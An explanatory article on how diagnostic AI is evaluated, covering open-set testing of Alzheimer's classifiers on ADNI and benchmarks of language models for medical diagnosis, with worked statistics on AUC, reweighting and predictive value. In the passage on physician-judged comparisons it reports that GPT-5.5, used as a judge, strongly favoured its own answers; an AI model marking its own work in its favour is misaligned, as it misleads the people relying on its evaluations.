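To train the program to recommend examinations, the researchers made a separate example from every possible combination of examinations in each training visit, which turned 3,986 visits into 180,682 examples. They rewarded the program for adding an examination if the result raised the probability of the right diagnosis and lowered the probability of the wrong one.

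The probability of "unknown" comes from a modified version of OpenMax that compares cases by 14 indicators instead of by their logits. Ten are cognitive tests or ratings, and the other four describe medical history and symptoms. For each known class, the program marks every indicator as inside or outside the normal range for that class, then compares the resulting pattern with patterns typical of the two classes:

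distance = √[ a² + (1 − b)² ]

Here a is the distance to the nearest typical pattern in the class, and b is the distance to the nearest one in the other class. If a and b run from 0 to 1, a textbook case of Alzheimer's has a = 0 and b = 1, which gives a combined distance of 0 from the Alzheimer's class. Someone halfway between the two classes has a combined distance of 0.71 from each. The larger the combined distance, the more probability the program moves to "unknown".

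### The results

The table gives the AUC for telling Alzheimer's visits from all others. The last three columns show the share of each group that the program handled correctly in the open test.

| Program | AUC, closed | AUC, open | Alzheimer's named | Normal named | Unknown rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-XGBoost | 0.978 | 0.840 | 55% | 33% | 89% |
| FCN-MLP | 0.973 | 0.917 | 92% | 90% | 15% |
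| OpenClinicalAI | 0.995 | 0.950 | 85% | 81% | 94% |

DenseNet-XGBoost uses MRI scans and, according to the 2021 paper, records of earlier visits. FCN-MLP combines MRI with basic and cognitive information. Both reject a case when their confidence falls below a threshold. The other five programs use only MRI, and their AUCs fell by 10 to 15 points, from 0.83–0.93 to 0.72–0.83.

OpenClinicalAI's overall accuracy on the open test was 92.5%, but a program that answered "unknown" at every visit would score 86.6%. Balanced accuracy over the three groups separates the programs more clearly. It works out at 87% for OpenClinicalAI, 66% for FCN-MLP, 59% for DenseNet-XGBoost and 33% for the program that always answers "unknown".

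These figures support the claim that a closed test can give far too high an AUC, but not the claim that closed-set performance is little help. The eight programs rank in nearly the same order on both tests, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. One of those swaps matters because anyone choosing among the seven older programs by closed-set AUC would have picked DenseNet-XGBoost, which scored eight points below FCN-MLP on the open test.

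### How much of the fall comes from the mix of visits

Because DenseNet-XGBoost needed an MRI in both tests, the restriction on examinations never changed for it. The tests differed only in the added visits, so the averaging rule for subgroups can show their effect.

The open test has 5,048 visits without Alzheimer's: 411 normal, 4,357 with mild impairment and 280 with memory concern. The normal visits make up 8.1% of these and the withheld groups 91.9%. If x is the AUC for Alzheimer's against the withheld groups, then

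0.840 = 0.081 × 0.978 + 0.919 × x

which gives x = 0.83. If the normal and withheld groups had equal weight, the AUC would be about 0.90.

This is a calculation from the published figures, not a result that Huang's group reports. It assumes that the program gave each Alzheimer's and normal visit the same score in both tests, and it ignores visits without an MRI. The papers don't include the split of the 122 discarded visits between Alzheimer's and normal, but every possible split gives an x between 0.826 and 0.830.

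The weights matter because they come from the way the researchers divided the data. They put every visit with mild impairment or memory concern into the test, but only about 14% of the Alzheimer's and normal visits. Across all of ADNI, normal visits make up 37% of those without Alzheimer's. The same calculation gives the AUC for other mixes:

| Normal visits among those without Alzheimer's | DenseNet-XGBoost | FCN-MLP |
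|---|---|---|
| 100% (closed test) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 37% (all of ADNI) | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 8% (open test) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0% | 0.83 | 0.91 |

So DenseNet-XGBoost would have fallen by about 9 points instead of 14 with ADNI's own proportions. Huang's group could fairly answer that healthy people are a minority in a memory clinic, so a clinic would be near the bottom of the table. That is a good reason to prefer the lower figures to 0.98, but the exact figure for a clinic depends on its patients.

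### Whether the varying examinations mattered

OpenClinicalAI's own fall, from 0.995 to 0.950, is harder to explain, because it met unknown classes and also had to choose among different examinations. Huang, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAPMax*, come close to separating the two. OpenAPMax is their name for the rejection step with the 14 indicators. They compared it with three other methods on the same cohort, with the unknown classes always present, and varied the information available. These are the AUCs for Alzheimer's:

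| Rejection method | Basic and cognitive information | The same plus MRI | Whatever each visit had |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 0.754 | 0.773 | 0.856 |
| Gen-Dis | 0.808 | 0.827 | 0.857 |
| OVRN | 0.757 | 0.768 | 0.834 |
| OpenAPMax | 0.951 | 0.965 | 0.950 |

Moving from the fixed set with MRI to varying examinations raised the AUC by three to eight points for three methods and lowered it by 1.5 points for OpenAPMax. The last column also includes more kinds of examination, and the middle one requires an MRI, so the two columns may also cover different visits. Even so, the unknown classes seem to lower the open-set scores much more than the missing examinations do.

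The benchmark may also make missing examinations look easier to handle than they are. Huang's group treats a missing examination as one that the hospital can't perform. In clinical records, which examinations are missing often depends on what doctors suspect. ADNI follows a research protocol, so its gaps probably depend more on study schedules and equipment.

OpenClinicalAI still has a practical advantage that its AUC doesn't measure. It gave an answer for all 5,353 visits and used an MRI for only 31% of them. The programs that require an MRI couldn't give an answer for 14% of the visits.

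### Mild impairment as an unknown class

Mild cognitive impairment is an odd choice of unknown disease. Doctors know it well, though this matters little because "unknown" here means unknown to the program. It is also often an early stage of Alzheimer's, the disease the programs were trained to recognise, and this affects what the AUC means.

*Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models*, a review of programs that predict dementia, lists studies using ADNI in which 24% to 57% of participants with mild impairment later developed dementia. Many of these people probably had early Alzheimer's disease when they were scanned. A program that gave their scans a high score may have detected real damage, but the benchmark counts this against it. Huang and colleagues themselves describe the boundary between the two conditions as blurred.

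The open test is useful because it measures whether a program can tell dementia from milder, related conditions, a distinction that matters to patients. Someone with mild impairment can often live independently, and in those studies at least 43% had not developed dementia by the end of follow-up. Telling them all that they have Alzheimer's dementia would be a serious mistake. The test is much weaker evidence about how the program would handle an unrelated disease.

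The 2021 paper states that all of a person's visits stay in one set, but the 2023 paper explains that someone whose diagnosis changed can count as a different person and appear in more than one. The three sets contain 1,025, 73 and 1,460 people, a total of 431 more than the cohort's 2,127. Someone in all three sets accounts for two of those extra entries, and at most 73 people can be in all three, so at least 358 people must appear in more than one set.

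This overlap could lower the open-set AUC. For example, a woman's visit with mild impairment might be in the test set and her later visit with Alzheimer's in the training set. A program that recognised her brain would give the earlier scan a high score for Alzheimer's, which would lower the AUC. Repeating the test without these people would show how much of the fall comes from recognising individuals.

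### Inputs that help to define the diagnosis

A more serious problem with OpenClinicalAI's high scores is that some of the tests it uses to recognise a diagnosis also helped doctors make that diagnosis. An and Jang kept memory test scores out of their program for this reason.

*Conversion to Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer's Disease Dementia Related to Apathy* lists ADNI's entry criteria for each group. Two of them are the Mini-Mental State Exam, a short test scored out of 30, and the Clinical Dementia Rating, a clinician's rating of how severe a person's dementia is. Both are also among OpenClinicalAI's 14 indicators, although the program uses the "sum of boxes" version of the Clinical Dementia Rating, which adds up ratings for separate areas such as memory and judgement.

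| | Normal | Mild impairment | Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Mental State Exam, to enter ADNI | 24–30 | 24–30 | 20–26 |
| Clinical Dementia Rating, to enter ADNI | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 or 1 |
| Sum of boxes, OpenClinicalAI's range | 0 | none | 2–18 |

People who enter ADNI with mild impairment must have a Clinical Dementia Rating of 0.5, which is impossible if every box is zero. They therefore fall outside OpenClinicalAI's normal range on this indicator by definition, which helps explain the program's AUC of 0.993 for telling normal visits from all others. Those whose boxes sum to between 0 and 2 also fall outside the Alzheimer's range, so it is reasonable to label them unknown.

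The developers also knew which conditions they would withhold. They chose the indicators from published diagnostic guidelines, including the 2011 guideline on mild cognitive impairment. The program had no training cases of this condition, but its design drew on medical knowledge of it, and developers couldn't prepare in that way for a disease they didn't expect.

Several results suggest that the indicators do most of the work:

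- Without the modified OpenMax step, Huang and colleagues report that OpenClinicalAI's open-set AUC was 0.880, below FCN-MLP's 0.917, and that it rejected only 33% of unknown visits.
- Replacing ordinary OpenMax with the indicator-based version raised the AUC of CNN-LRP, one of the MRI-only programs, from 0.830 to 0.928. The share of unknown visits it rejected went from 29% to 99%.
- The same replacement raised FCN-MLP's AUC from 0.926 to 0.958. It then rejected 99.6% of unknown visits and correctly named 88% of Alzheimer's visits and 93% of normal ones, all better than OpenClinicalAI.
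- OpenClinicalAI settled 3,204 of the 5,353 visits using only basic and cognitive information.

A high score on this benchmark doesn't show how much the program adds to the cognitive tests it is given, because those tests already provide much of the basis for a specialist's diagnosis. Including them is fair if the goal is to reproduce that diagnosis in a place without specialists, since the results are cheap and useful and a doctor would have them too. To measure what the program adds, researchers could compare its answers with a diagnosis that doesn't depend on the same tests, such as one from an autopsy, or compare the program with a simple rule based on the test scores.

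Circularity makes OpenClinicalAI's success less impressive, but it can't explain why the MRI-only programs' AUCs fell so much on the open test, because those programs had no cognitive scores.

### Two figures for the same improvement

The 2023 paper gives two figures for how much OpenClinicalAI improves the AUC for Alzheimer's. The introduction gives 11.02 points, which is its lead over DenseNet-XGBoost, and the results section gives 2.47 points, which is its lead over FCN-MLP with ordinary OpenMax.

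The smaller figure is the fairer estimate of what OpenClinicalAI adds, because it comes from the comparison with FCN-MLP, which also used cognitive information and did much better on the open test than DenseNet-XGBoost. There is still a case for the larger figure, which comes from the comparison with DenseNet-XGBoost, since that program had the best closed-set AUC of the older programs and had served as the baseline in 2021.

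Even the 2.47 points are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.930 to 0.966 for OpenClinicalAI and 0.903 to 0.945 for FCN-MLP with OpenMax. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing 2,500 visits at random, as if every visit came from a different person, although the 305 Alzheimer's visits came from only 109 people. For the closed test, they drew 2,500 visits from a set of 716, which makes those intervals about half as wide as they should be.

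AUC also leaves out much of the improvement in rejecting unknown visits. FCN-MLP with OpenMax rejected 58% of them and correctly identified 73% of Alzheimer's visits and 66% of normal ones. OpenClinicalAI scored 12 to 36 percentage points higher on all three. The indicators probably account for much of that gain, given how much they improved FCN-MLP.

### Volunteers and memory-clinic patients

Clinical AIBench did little to lift the third restriction, on selected and cleaned records. According to *BDNF Val66Met moderates episodic memory decline and tau biomarker increases*, ADNI broadly excluded people with significant physical, psychiatric or neurological disorders other than Alzheimer's. A memory clinic also sees people with other kinds of dementia or several conditions at once. Huang's group acknowledges that the program still needs a prospective clinical study and can only use data that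 meets ADNI's standards.

The group can reasonably reply that ADNI's 67 sites used many different scanners, and that a public dataset lets other researchers check the results. But relying on one cohort also has drawbacks. Afrashtehmehr, Moghaddasi and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinical Generalizability Gap in AI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 56 studies from 2013 to 2023 and found that 63% used only ADNI, while 7% included validation at several centres. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, another review, warns that repeated scans and overlapping sites in such datasets can inflate results, and describes a test in an independent health system as more informative.

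No other group seems to have repeated the Clinical AIBench comparison, but some researchers have tested similar classifiers outside ADNI. *Alzheimer's disease diagnosis support for brain perfusion SPECT scans* describes a study by Klöppel and colleagues, who trained a classifier on ADNI and then applied it to patients at a memory clinic. Its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.76, a larger drop than any program had on Clinical AIBench. The clinic had different patients and records of more variable quality, and we can't tell from the two figures how much each contributed to the drop.

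Performance doesn't always drop so much when a classifier is tested in a new place. *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction* applied an MRI classifier to a Chinese cohort without retraining it, and its AUC for Alzheimer's against normal was 0.913. Among a small group of participants whose ages matched the training data, it was 0.962. These results show that the classifier worked in a new country, but this external validation was still a closed-set test, so it didn't measure how the classifier handles conditions it hadn't been trained to recognize.

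Other external tests have had mixed results. The classifiers in *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* lost accuracy on two outside datasets, although additional training on one of them recovered part of the loss. *Individualized prediction of clinical progression to dementia using plasma biomarkers* tested a model that predicts which people with mild impairment will develop dementia. The model's C-index was 0.77 in one outside cohort and 0.56, only slightly better than chance, in another.

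## Diagnostic language models and fixed answer lists

OpenClinicalAI could give only three answers: Alzheimer's, normal and unknown. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes its diagnosis as text, so it can name any disease that appears in its training data. It has no fixed set of classes and does not have to divide 100% probability among a few conditions.

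A language model can name any diagnosis, but many benchmarks limit it to a fixed list. A multiple-choice question describes a patient and might list four diagnoses, one of which is right. For that question, the four options work like the known classes of a closed-set test. But the list comes from the question, not from the model's training, so deleting the options lets the model answer with any diagnosis again.

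Multiple choice is popular because a computer can mark thousands of answers at almost no cost. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google staff, treats such tests as a necessary first step that can't validate real-world performance.

Studies of language models test several kinds of gap, and a model can cope with one and fail at another:

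| What is missing | What the model may still know |
|---|---|
| The right answer, from a question's options | The disease, from its training text |
| The disease, from a database that the model consults | The disease, from its training text |
| The case, because it appeared after training ended | The disease, and similar cases |

None of these makes the disease an unknown class. Developers train these models on so much text that few established diseases are likely to be missing from it, though outsiders usually can't check the training data.

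### Taking away the right option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", leaving the patient descriptions unchanged. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should have chosen the new option. All six models were less accurate on the 68 altered questions, with drops ranging from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to 38 for Llama 3.3-70B. The two with the smallest drops, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

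The drop may have occurred because the model had been matching the description to the most familiar option, or because it had memorised the published question. The model may also avoid "none of the other answers" because that option is seldom right in exams. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, cite work of this kind as evidence that high multiple-choice scores come partly from cues in the options.

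"None of the other answers" was correct in every altered question, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. As with rejection in image classifiers, a full test would also count how often a model picks "none" when the correct answer is listed.

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) removed the options, using a method called CRAFT-MD. GPT-4 chose the right diagnosis from four options in 82% of cases. Given the same written descriptions without options, it was right in 49%. When it also had to gather the information by talking to a simulated patient, it was right in 26%.

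Guessing accounts for some of the difference between 82% and 49%. If a model knows the answer in a share p of cases and guesses among k options in the rest, its accuracy is

p + (1 − p) ÷ k

With p = 0.49 and k = 4, that gives 62%. The other 20 points could come from GPT-4 recognising an answer it would not have produced unprompted, from ruling out bad options, or from stricter marking of free text.

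The options also give the model a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors have to draw up this list themselves. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), a study published in April found that language models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at producing the list. The researchers had switched off web search and reasoning, as Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* notes, so the study may underestimate what the models can do in normal use.

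### The same patients in both formats

GPT-4 dates from 2023. ClinEdge repeats the comparison with much newer systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5. It consists of 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic and nearly all with an X-ray or other image. Six scenarios appear twice, once with answer options and once without. Seven systems answered both versions, giving 42 pairs of answers.

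In 16 of the 42 pairs, the system passed one version and failed the other. It passed only the free-response version in ten of these pairs and only the multiple-choice version in six.

| Scenario | Passed with options | Passed without options |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerative disease of the neck | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| The other five together | 7 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
| All six | 8 of 42 | 12 of 42 |

Six of the ten changes in favour of free response come from the neck scenario. Without it, the systems did slightly better with options. Sharma and colleagues likewise conclude that neither format is easier overall.

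The experiment shows that passing one version is a poor guide to passing the other, but the researchers would have to repeat each version several times to measure how much of that comes from the format. They conclude that the effect of format is real because the confidence interval for the share of changed verdicts (25% to 53%) excludes zero. Zero is the wrong comparison because each system answered each version only once, and a system that gets the same question twice may pass one time and fail the other. The passing standards also differed. A multiple-choice answer needed the right option and sound reasoning, while a free response had to amount to acceptable care.

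Across all 32 cases, the systems passed 47 of 224 evaluations, or 21%, and no system passed more than eight cases. This is a poor estimate of how they would do in a clinic, because a case qualified only if it had a feature that experts expected to mislead the systems. In nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option, so checking one system's answer against another's would often have missed the mistake.

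### Four blistering diseases and a perfect AUC

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a fixed list of four autoimmune diseases: pemphigus vulgaris, mucous membrane pemphigoid, bullous pemphigoid and linear IgA bullous dermatosis. The 200 patients, 50 with each disease, had sores or blisters in the mouth. Biopsies and immune tests had established their diagnoses, but the models received only a medical history, the symptoms and a photograph. The models had to assign each disease a probability, and the four had to total 100%. Like softmax in an image classifier, the prompt left no probability for a disease outside the list.

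Claude Opus 4.7 named the right disease in 92% of cases and Gemini Pro 3 in 86%. Claude's AUC was 1.000 for three of the diseases and 0.993 for linear IgA disease.

One of the three was mucous membrane pemphigoid, yet Claude's specificity for it was only 90.7%. Claude gave that diagnosis to 14 of the 150 patients who had something else, and 12 of those 14 had linear IgA disease. The AUC can be perfect despite these errors because it depends only on how patients rank by their probability of having the disease. Suppose every patient with mucous membrane pemphigoid gets a probability of at least 60% for it, while a patient with linear IgA disease gets 45% for mucous membrane pemphigoid, 40% for linear IgA disease and 15% for the other two diseases combined. This patient ranks below everyone with mucous membrane pemphigoid, so the AUC stays perfect, but the model's diagnosis is still wrong.

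The study is good evidence that both models can usually tell these four diseases apart without a biopsy. It also shows which two diseases the models confuse, since both gave the same wrong answer for the same 12 patients with linear IgA disease.

Balancing the four groups made the accuracy lower than it would be with a more typical mix, because linear IgA disease, the hardest of the four, made up a quarter of the test. When Abou-Bakr and colleagues recalculated the results for an illustrative clinic in which it made up 5% of cases, accuracy rose to 96.8% for Claude and 94.0% for Gemini. The gap between the models shrank from 6.0 points to 2.8, and its confidence interval then included zero.

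Reweighting the four diseases can't account for patients who have a fifth. Mouth sores have many other causes, such as lichen planus and herpes. If a tenth of the patients had one of these other causes, a model restricted to the same four answers would be right about 83% of the time (0.9 × 92%). In ordinary use, the model could give other answers, so it might well recognise lichen planus. It might also mistake pemphigus for lichen planus, an error that the four-item list rules out. The study doesn't measure how often either would happen.

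Claude's confidence ratings gave a useful warning of its errors. It rated its confidence as low for 18 patients, and 14 of its 16 errors were among them. Gemini never reported low confidence, and it rated its confidence as high for eight of its 28 errors. But the study can't show whether either model's confidence would also drop for a patient with none of the four diseases.

The selection of patients also makes the perfect AUCs hard to generalize to a clinic. Patients needed complete records, a good photograph and a definite diagnosis, and the researchers excluded 34 of the 234 they screened. They describe the cases as consecutive, but a series of patients taken in order of arrival would be unlikely to include exactly 50 with each disease. They call the test closed-set and warn against interpreting an AUC of 1.000 as perfect discrimination in practice.

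### Marking an answer that isn't on a list

Without a fixed list of answers, someone has to decide whether a free-text answer is right. If the reference diagnosis is bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, an answer that also names the bacterium should count as correct. Longer answers that include advice are harder to judge.

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, break it into smaller ones. Their benchmark has 2,756 cases from online medical communities in which a verified physician had replied to a question. A language model turns each physician's reply into a list of criteria, with points for including the right advice and penalties for harmful or false statements. Another model checks the answer against each criterion, and the score is

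points earned, minus penalties ÷ all the points available

with a minimum of zero. Suppose a case has three good pieces of advice worth 10, 5 and 5 points, and a penalty of 5 for recommending an unnecessary antibiotic. A model that includes the first two pieces of advice but also recommends the antibiotic gets (10 + 5 − 5) ÷ 20, or 50%.

GPT-5.2 had the highest score of the 38 models, 39.2%. This is not the percentage of patients it diagnosed correctly, because a model can name the right disease and still lose most of the points by leaving out advice that the physician gave. The marking is also imperfect. On a sample of 50 cases, the marking scores had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a language model that gave a single overall mark.

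*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used no answer key. It took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, and had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, but its answers also won more often than they lost on questions from another source.

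These comparisons rank the answers but do not show how many were correct, since the better of two answers can still be wrong. When language models judged the same pairs, they generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but differed on the rest, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. If a benchmark uses a language model as judge, the model's marking therefore needs to be checked against human marking, particularly if the model is also one of the systems being tested.

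### Cases published after training

A model's training data may include a published case and its solution. Removing the answer options doesn't solve this problem, which resembles the leakage from case reports into the rare-disease database. LiveMedBench adds new cases every week, so that each model can be tested on some that appeared after its training data ended.

Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on those newer cases than on the full set. The largest fall was 4.0 percentage points, for Kimi-K2. Yan and colleagues attribute the falls partly to models having memorised older cases and partly to outdated medical knowledge. The newer cases may also be harder. The 32 falls are not independent evidence, because many of the models were tested on the same new cases.

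The researchers then gave six models access to medical references while they answered cases from January 2026. These are the scores for three of them:

| Model | All cases | January 2026 | January 2026, with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

Providing references recovered the whole loss on newer cases for Qwen3-14B, a small model, and about a seventh of it for GPT-5.2. This suggests that Qwen3-14B lacked knowledge it could look up. But references might have raised its score on the older cases just as much, which the experiment didn't test. A cleaner design would add a second model whose training ended later and compare both models' scores on cases from before and after the first model's cutoff. If only the first model did worse on the newer cases, greater difficulty would be unlikely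 to explain the drop.

Most new cases involve known diseases, so a test on recent cases checks for memorisation and current knowledge. It gives little evidence of how a model would respond to a disease not yet described when its training ended.

### A disease missing from the database

*GraphDx* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connects language models to a database of diseases, their typical features and the tests that can reveal those features. The program ranks diseases by adding points for each typical feature the patient has and subtracting points for each one the patient lacks. It then passes the ranking to the language model, along with suggested questions and tests. The model uses these as hints and writes the diagnosis itself.

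To see what happens when the right disease is absent, the researchers used hospital cases whose diseases they had excluded from the database. The scores below are for the model DeepSeek-V3, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Cases | Model alone | Model with database |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, 200 hospital cases | 6.60 | 8.27 |
| Disease missing from the database | 6.66 | 7.65 |

The database still helped when it lacked the disease, but its advantage over the model alone fell from 1.7 points to 1.0. The model alone scored about the same on both sets, so the cases were probably of similar difficulty, and the missing entries likely caused most of the fall. Some of the advice is useful even without the right entry. For example, chest pain is a reason for an ECG whatever its cause.

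Tan and colleagues call this an open-set evaluation, but the model could still name a missing disease from its own training and didn't have to recognise it as unknown. The researchers had used DeepSeek-V3 to generate the database's notes on each disease, so leaving out an entry withheld information that the model could have generated itself. The result suggests that the model can cope with gaps in a reference source. A program such as the rare-disease ranker, which can only sort the diseases in its database, could not have named the missing disease.

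### Asking for evidence before answering

In most of these tests, the model receives all its information at the start, after someone has decided what is relevant. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, removed that help as well as the answer list. Their benchmark, SDBench, uses 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient, followed by a series of turns:

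1. The model asks about the patient's history or examination, orders specific tests, or commits to a diagnosis.
2. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and releases only what the question or test would reveal. It refuses vague requests.
3. When the first model commits to a diagnosis, a third model compares it with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, which means that the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

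A model that must choose which tests to order can fail by never ordering the one that would have settled the diagnosis. Evaluating it on a complete written case cannot reveal this failure, because the case already includes the test result.

At first, the gatekeeper replied "not available" when the published case didn't mention a test, which revealed to the model that the real doctors had not thought the test worth doing. The researchers changed the gatekeeper so that it invents a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. This removes the clue, but it also makes every test available, which is more generous than Clinical AIBench, where the available examinations vary.

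Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the favourite, and a third objects to expensive tests that add little. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the latest results in October, alongside a paper in *Science*:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
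|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references. Without them, they scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). In simulation, the best systems are now far more accurate than individual physicians, even when the systems have no list of answers and must choose their own tests. The emergency cases are the more important addition because they show that the lead doesn't depend on rare diseases and puzzles picked for teaching, although it is smaller there, at 33 points instead of 47. Neither comparison included a team of specialists.

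Memorisation probably does not explain the lead on the journal cases. In the 2025 version of the study, the researchers held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which had appeared after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on those as on the older ones.

The journal cases include no patients who are healthy or have harmless complaints. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. On such cases, a system that treats every case as serious is penalized only for the cost of the tests. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show the false alarm rate on them either.

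The false alarm rate matters most where serious disease is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a serious disease and the system detects 80% of them, or 40 people. If it wrongly finds serious disease in 2% of the other 950, 19 people get a false alarm. If it does so in 20%, 190 people do. A system that scores 83% on the journal cases could have either rate.

ClinEdge has one case that describes a harmless problem in alarming terms, and a system passes it only if it doesn't escalate. Measuring a false-alarm rate would take hundreds of such cases. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. If the study enrolls patients as they arrive, many of them should have nothing serious.

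## From a test result to a claim about use in a clinic

A hospital that is considering a classifier usually has test results from somewhere else and none from its own patients. To predict how the classifier will do there, it has to rely on an argument like this:

1. The classifier scored X on the test.
2. The clinic's patients, examinations and records resemble the test's.
3. The score measures what matters in the clinic.
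4. So the classifier will perform at about X in the clinic.

Even a perfectly run test shows only how the classifier scored on that test. The hospital needs separate evidence that its patients are similar to those in the test and that the score measures what matters for use in the clinic.

### What evidence the argument needs

The score has to be a fair measurement for the patients in the test. That takes enough patients, reliable diagnoses, no overlap with the training set, and settings that nobody adjusted after seeing the results. *NeuroPlast* (Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the last two can matter. Its program for skin images was 81.7% accurate when pictures of the same lesion could be in both the training and test sets, and 79.5% when they couldn't. Its chest X-ray program was 97.9% accurate with a training schedule that the researchers devised after seeing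 the standard one fail on those X-rays, and 92.5% with a general rule that they applied to all their datasets.

The clinic has to resemble the test only in the ways that affect the score. To check this, a hospital needs to know whom the researchers left out and why, which conditions the remaining patients had, and how its own patients compare. A mismatch doesn't mean that the classifier will do worse in the clinic. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for appraising studies of prediction models, that bias can make a model look worse than it is.

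If a clinic sees the same kinds of patients as the test included but in different proportions, and the study reports an AUC against each kind of control, the clinic can reweight those AUCs to match its own patients. It can't do this for a disease that nobody in the test had, so after a closed-set test it has to guess how the program will classify patients with unfamiliar diseases.

Even a fair score from similar patients may measure the wrong thing. Vaussenat's skin program was right about four times in five but caught only 45% of melanomas. Two thirds of the images showed ordinary moles, and the program recognised 96% of those, so its accuracy mostly reflects how well it recognises moles.

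A program's accuracy can also differ from the accuracy of the doctors who use it, since a doctor may overrule a right answer or accept a wrong one. Kagiyama and colleagues therefore ask researchers to measure the performance of both. The hospital also has to run the version that the researchers tested, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking performance again after any substantial software update.

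### How many flagged patients have the disease

A doctor whose patient has just been flagged wants to know how likely it is that the patient has the disease. This is the **positive predictive value**, the share of flagged patients who are diseased:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of all patients who have the disease.

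Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have cancer, and uses a program whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The program flags 45 of the cancers and 95 of the 950 benign cases. Of the 140 flagged patients, 32% have cancer.

Now suppose that 100 of the benign cases involve conditions the program never trained on, and that it flags 47% of those cases, as the leading programs did in the 2019 skin challenge. It still flags 10% of the other 850 benign cases.

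| Benign cases | Cancers flagged | Benign cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All like those in the test | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 100 untrained, 47% of them flagged | 45 | 132 | 25% |
| 100 untrained, none of them flagged | 45 | 85 | 35% |

In the middle row, specificity falls only from 90% to 86%, but 37 more people get a false alarm. Unfamiliar conditions can also raise the predictive value, as in the last row, if they look less like cancer than the familiar ones do.

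A negative answer is about equally reliable in all three rows, with 99.4% of unflagged patients free of cancer. It would be less reliable if some of the cancers were unfamiliar too. If five of the 50 were of a type the program always missed, it would miss nine or ten cancers instead of five.

Predictive value also depends heavily on how common the disease is. The same sensitivity and specificity can give a predictive value of 90% if half the patients have cancer and 8% if one in a hundred does. A study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without cancer can report the 90% figure, which would badly mislead a screening clinic.

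### External validation can still be closed

The usual way to address doubts about whether test data resemble a clinic's data is external validation, which means testing on data from elsewhere, but this is still uncommon. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) searched nine leading medical informatics journals for papers on machine learning from 2010 to 2023 and found that 3.7% mentioned external validation. Of those 239 papers, 232 were from the last five years. The search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords, and many of the papers may not have presented a new model, so the share of new classifiers that were externally validated is probably higher.

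External validation shows what happens when the source of the data changes. It shows nothing about unknown diseases unless the researchers include some.

*Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection* (Ju, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of programs that examine fatty deposits in the arteries of the neck. The pooled AUC was 0.96 for 27 studies that used ordinary test sets and 0.86 for seven that used external ones. Nearly all the programs chose between two answers, such as plaque or no plaque, or stable or vulnerable plaque, so their tests contained no unknown classes and the gap must have other causes.

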